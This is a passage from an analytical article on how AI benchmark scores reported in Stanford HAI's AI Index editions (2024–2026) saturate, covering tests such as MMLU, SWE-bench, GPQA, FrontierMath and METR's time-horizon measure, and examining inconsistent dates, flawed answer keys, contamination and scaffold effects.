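Of the tests under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The share of newer tests already saturated fits the AI Index's claim that saturation comes quickly, at least for the tests that developers like to report. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study had little chance of detecting one. Larger tests were less saturated, at least partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the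 formula. Tests written by experts were also less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

Neither study directly confirms the AI Index's figures, because each measures something different. But together they support the weaker claim that many popular tests stop being informative within a few years.

### Nine tests on one chart

The 2024 edition's best-known illustration of all this is the chart that compares AI with people on nine tests. The value for each year is

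100 × (best AI score ÷ human score).

The table shows this value for six of the tests, calculated from the 2021 edition's record for ImageNet and the latest available record for the others. It also shows the AI system's errors as a percentage of human errors, and the highest possible value, which a perfect system would reach.

| Test | Best AI score | Human score | Chart value | AI errors as % of human errors | Highest possible value |
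|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-5 | 98.8 | 94.9 | 104.1 | 24 | 105.4 |
| VQA | 84.3 | 80.78 | 104.4 | 82 | 123.8 |
| aNLI | 93.65 | 92.9 | 100.8 | 89 | 107.6 |
| MMLU | 90.04 | 89.8 | 100.3 | 98 | 111.4 |
| Visual Commonsense Reasoning | 81.6 | 85 | 96.0 | 123 | 117.6 |
| MATH | 84.3 | 90 | 93.7 | 157 | 111.1 |

ImageNet and VQA end up at almost the same height, but the results are very different. On ImageNet, the machine makes about a quarter as many errors as the human annotator. On VQA, it loses about four-fifths as many points as people do, and much of that loss may come from differences in wording. On MATH, the best system got more than one and a half times as many problems wrong as the medalist who set the baseline, even though 93.7 looks close to human level.

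The scale also has a different top and bottom for each test. A perfect ImageNet system would reach only 105.4, so its line had to flatten soon after it passed 100. Blind guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions gets 25% right, which appears on the chart as 28% of human performance, while guessing on Visual Commonsense Reasoning would appear as about 7%. The chart is therefore a rough guide to whether AI was above or below the chosen baseline, but it is unreliable for judging how far above or below, or which abilities were improving fastest.

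### The crossing dates

The text beside the chart gives the years in which AI surpassed humans on four tasks, and three of those years conflict with earlier editions. The year for image classification is 2015, as before. The text gives 2017 for basic reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1), but the 2021 edition gave September 2018. It gives 2020 for visual reasoning (VQA) and 2021 for language inference (aNLI), but the 2022 edition showed AI still about one point below humans on both at the end of 2021. The 2023 AI Index also stated that AI did not beat the human score on aNLI until 2022.

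The 2024 edition doesn't explain the differences. Its appendix gives sources for only three of the nine tests on the chart (MATH, MMLU and Visual Commonsense Reasoning), and the disputed dates are all for other tests.

A dating rule in the 2023 appendix may explain part of the VQA discrepancy. For many tests, the staff dated a result by the year the paper first appeared online but took the score from its latest version. If a team posted a paper in November 2021 and added a better result six months later, that result counted for 2021. Something like this seems to have happened with VQA. The 2022 edition listed the 2021 record as 79.8%, below the human score. The 2024 edition gives the last yearly gain as 1.84%, and the 2022 record was 84.3%, so the 2021 record must have been revised to about 82.8%. With that revision, VQA results passed the human score in 2021, still a year later than the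 date in the text.

The remaining differences could come from how someone read the chart, which has one value per year, joined by lines. The best aNLI score was 91.9% in 2021 and 93.65% in 2022, so the line crosses the human score of 92.9% between those years. Someone who took the last year marked before the crossing would write down 2021. The same method gives 2017 for SQuAD 1.1 and, with the revised score, 2020 for VQA. This explanation is only a guess, because the method would give 2014 for ImageNet, where the text has the correct year, 2015.

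A one-year error is large compared with the time these tests lasted. SQuAD 1.1 dates from August 2016, so if systems had passed people on it in 2017, they would have taken at most 16 months, not the 25 months given in the 2021 edition. Any claim that systems now pass people on tests faster than they used to depends on accurate dates.

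## The harder tests, from MMLU to SWE-bench, and how long they lasted

Scores on most of the main tests in the 2024 edition came close to their ceilings within two years. The table shows the best scores, in percent, from the 2024 AI Index and from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A dash means the edition printed no top score.

| Test | What it asks for | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
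|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice answers in 57 subjects | 90.0 | 92.3 | – |
| GSM8K | Solutions to grade-school word problems | 97 | 97.7 | – |
| MATH | Solutions to competition problems | 84.3 | 97.9 | – |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 96.3 | 100 | – |
| GPQA, main set | Answers to graduate-level science questions | 41.0 | – | – |
| GPQA, diamond set | The same, on a harder selection | – | 87.7 | 93 |
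| MMMU | Answers to college questions with pictures | 59.4 | 78.2 | 88.2 |
| SWE-bench, full set | Fixes for real software problems | 4.8 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same, on a human-checked selection | – | 71.7 | 76.8 |

### MMLU and its answer key

Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, 0.2 points above the human baseline, but that score depended on an unusual way of asking the questions. The standard method is to show the model five solved examples and take its first answer. With that method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023).

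To reach 90.0%, Google had Gemini Ultra write 32 step-by-step solutions to each question. Google used the most common answer if enough of the solutions agreed, and otherwise used the answer the model gave without working through the steps. Always taking the most common of the 32 answers gave 85.0%. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the full procedure, so Gemini Ultra was ahead on that measure, but it was behind GPT-4 with the simpler method. The full procedure accounted for more than six points of Gemini Ultra's score, about 30 times its lead over the human baseline.

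Stanford HAI raised this problem in the 2025 edition, noting that other developers had not used Google's technique. It added that developers' MMLU scores could differ by up to five percentage points from those academic researchers later measured. In the year after Google's result, the record rose only 2.3 points, to 92.3%. One of OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, set the new record.

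MMLU scores may not have had much room left to rise. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from a manual check of 5,700 questions, that 6.49% of the whole test had errors. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others had several right answers or none. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors. A model that always gave the true answer could therefore score as low as about 93.5%. Gains above that level could come from reproducing mistakes in the answer key.

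MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU from 2024, removes many of the faulty and trivial questions and offers ten answer options instead of four. Stanford HAI reports that it widened the gap between two versions of GPT-4 from 1% to 9%, and that rewording the prompt changed scores by about 2% instead of 4% to 5%. MMLU-Pro separated models well for about a year and a half, but the best score rose from 84.0% in the 2025 edition of the AI Index to 91.2% in the 2026 edition, where the top 15 models were within about four points of each other.

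### Mathematics and short programs

The 97% for GSM8K in the 2024 AI Index came from GPT-4 Code Interpreter, which can write and run programs to do the arithmetic in the test's roughly 8,000 word problems. The 2025 edition describes the next record, 97.72%, as a significant improvement on a 2023 high of 91%, but it was less than one point above the 97% that the previous edition gave for 2023. Perhaps the staff excluded systems that run code when they revised the older figure, but that is not confirmed in the edition.

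GSM8K also had a contamination problem, meaning that some models had been trained on its questions. Researchers at Scale AI wrote new, similar problems and compared models' scores on the two sets. According to Stanford HAI, they found significant contamination in many models. A very high GSM8K score could therefore come partly from memorization, although the problems are easy enough that a strong model could probably solve them without it.

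The 2026 edition's claim that 42% of GSM8K's questions are invalid is almost certainly a misreading of a study by Truong and colleagues (2025), who used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions for experts to review. The edition's chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If 42% of the whole test were invalid, it would be very hard to explain how several models scored around 96%.

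MATH lasted longer. The best system solved 6.9% of its competition problems in 2021, 84.3% in 2023 and 97.9% in January 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini set the record. The gain from 2023 to 2025 removed 87% of the remaining errors and took the record past the medalist's 90%.

HumanEval has 164 problems, each with tests that the finished program must pass. The 96.3% in the 2024 AI Index came from AgentCoder, a scaffold around GPT-4. One copy of the model writes the program, another writes tests for it, and the system runs the tests and sends failures back for correction. OpenAI had reported 67% for the original GPT-4 without this help, so AgentCoder's score reflects what GPT-4 could do with a chance to check its work rather than the model's ability alone. A year later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 100% with a special prompting strategy.

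None of GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval has its own section in the 2026 edition.

### GPQA and MMMU

Models had much more room to improve on the tests of expert reasoning in 2024. GPT-4 with web search got 41.0% of GPQA's science questions right, when guessing would get 25%. Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% on MMMU, which has roughly 11,500 questions. Its scores ranged from 78.3% in the humanities and social sciences to 47.1% in technology and engineering.

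Stanford HAI reported one-year gains of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA and 18.8 on MMMU. The GPQA figure uses the diamond set, a selection of 198 questions, on which the best score rose from 38.8% to 87.7%. The 41.0% in the previous edition is for the main set, so it isn't comparable with these scores. OpenAI's o3 set the new record in December 2024, when GPQA was 13 months old, and was the first model to pass the expert baseline of about 81%.

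By the 2026 edition, the best diamond score was 93%, or about 14 wrong answers. With so few questions, chance alone can move a score by a few points, so the diamond set no longer ranks the best models reliably.

The best MMMU score rose to 88.2% in the same edition. Its MMMU chart compares models with the best human expert (88.6%), whereas the earlier charts used a medium-level expert (82.6%). Models had already passed the medium-level expert in 2025, but were still 0.4 points below the best expert in February 2026.

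### SWE-bench

SWE-bench is closer to a programmer's job. Its 2,294 problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. A system receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the fault is gone and the rest of the program still works.

The best system in the 2024 AI Index, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 4.8% of the problems, or about 110, when it was given a list of the files that the real fix had changed. When a simple search program had to find the files, it solved 1.96%, or about 45.

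The 2025 edition reports that performance rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. These scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human reviewers had judged clear and fair. The 4.4% is most likely from Claude 2 again, using the search program on this smaller set. If so, the change of problems alone more than doubled its score. The 71.7% is OpenAI's figure for o3.

Scaffolds had changed as well. Claude 2 had one chance to write a fix from the files the search returned, while later systems could look around the code, run it and try again. Results in the 2026 edition on SWE-bench Lite, another smaller selection, give some idea of how much the scaffold matters. Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 56.7% and 60.3% in three different scaffolds. In KGCompass, one of those scaffolds, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet raised the score from 46.0% to 58.3%. Among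 modern scaffolds, then, the choice of model made the larger difference. Moving from a single attempt to repeated attempts probably made a much larger one.

Stanford HAI says in one passage that SWE-bench Verified performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, but in another that the best system in February 2026 solved 76.8% of the problems. The first passage describes a chart scaled to human baselines, so "close to 100%" must mean close to human level, not that AI solved almost every problem. The edition doesn't print the baseline, but the two figures together suggest it is somewhere near 77%.

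The starting point of 60% is harder to explain, because o3's 71.7% would appear as 93% on a scale with a baseline of 77%. The staff may have left o3 out because nobody outside OpenAI could use it yet, or they may have used scores from a weaker scaffold. The 76.8% also comes from a chart on which every model uses the same simple scaffold, which o3 did not use for its 71.7%. The rise from 71.7% to 76.8% therefore probably understates how much the models improved.

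In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct fixes because the programmer had not used a particular name or method, and others checked for features the description never mentioned. The share of flawed problems in the whole test is lower, because the staff examined problems that models tended to fail. Still, 82 problems are 16% of the test's 500, so a system that relied only on the descriptions might not score far above 84%.

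OpenAI also found that the leading models it tested, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, evidently because they had seen this material in training. Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a score in the high 70s could understate or overstate programming ability. Much of the remaining room for improvement on the test was clearly not worth pursuing.

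### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by using a web browser or running programs. The 2024 edition covered two tests of agents. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested models in eight settings, including online shopping, databases and a card game. GPT-4 led with an overall score of 4.01, followed by Claude 2 at 2.49. Scores are scaled so that the tested models average about 1, so they show that GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals but not how many tasks it completed.

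MLAgentBench tests whether agents can improve machine-learning programs by running experiments. In the first version of *MLAgentBench* (2023), Huang, Vora and colleagues reported success rates of almost 90% on an old, well-known dataset, about 10% on recent competitions and 0% on a new research challenge. The older tasks may have been easier, but contamination would also produce this pattern.

The AI Index did not keep either test for long. Stanford HAI wrote that few agent benchmarks had been widely adopted because the tasks are so varied and complex. It moved to other tests, including RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended research tasks, such as making code run faster. More than 60 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, so researchers could compare people and AI given the same amount of time.

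With two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. An expert may need most of the first two hours to understand the task, which makes the agents' early lead look larger. The longer budgets combine several attempts and count the best, so 32 hours for a person means four eight-hour attempts. The results suggest that people gained more from extra time than agents did in 2024, but neither was tested on a single 32-hour project.

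The 2026 edition's section on agents covers six tests but not RE-Bench. On OSWorld, where agents operate an ordinary computer, the best score reached 66.3%, compared with about 72% for computer science students. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, the best score rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%.

A change of data source can break such a series, as happened with GAIA, a test of general assistants. The 2025 edition gave the best score in 2024 as 65.1%, while the 2026 edition reported a rise from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% that September. The apparent drop of 45 points at the start of 2025 arose because the staff had switched to a different leaderboard, run from Princeton University.

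### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

The 2025 edition named several replacements for the saturated tests. The two best known are Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,700 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects. Its makers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model got it right, which partly explains the low initial scores. The highest was 8.8%, by OpenAI's o1.

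The test's makers thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. They were somewhat too optimistic, as the record in the 2026 edition is 38.3%. Anthropic later reported 74.2% for its model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That model used tools, so its score is hard to compare with o1's, because being able to look things up makes a test of specialist knowledge easier.

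FrontierMath consists of original problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. The research group Epoch AI released it in late 2024, when the best of six models solved 2%. OpenAI soon reported 25.2% for o3. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, TechCrunch reported that Epoch AI had measured only about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, which probably had more computing time.

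Tier 4 is a separate, harder set of problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025. The best score was about 5% at launch and 31.3% at the end of 2025. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the technology site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The 2% and 97.6% scores come from different problems, so they can't be compared directly. The 2025 edition had reported that FrontierMath's creators hoped it would challenge AI systems for years.

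### Measuring task length and consistency

Writing ever harder questions is expensive if each set lasts only a year or two. The evaluation group METR, which made RE-Bench, uses a scale without a fixed top. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. In the method it introduced in 2025, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

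p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 90% of three-hour tasks.

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, unlike the agents that had fallen behind on RE-Bench two years earlier.

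The time-horizon scale has no upper limit in principle, but the supply of long tasks is limited. To measure a horizon of several weeks, METR would need tasks that take people that long, and it would have to pay people to do them. The tasks also have to be checkable, and much of a programmer's or researcher's work is hard to score. A time horizon is set at a 50% success rate, so a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length.

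Models also do poorly on some tasks that people find easy. The 2026 edition reports that the best model read an analog clock correctly about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. When models were wrong, they were typically off by one to three hours, while people were typically off by three minutes.

Kelly and colleagues at Google built a test on this idea. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which would normally count as saturation. When models got credit only for being right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of the question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

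A drop of that size can happen without any change in ability. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The 86% figure is more useful to someone who relies on a model for the same simple job every day. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and don't show how badly it can fail. In their test, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with those errors than with text.
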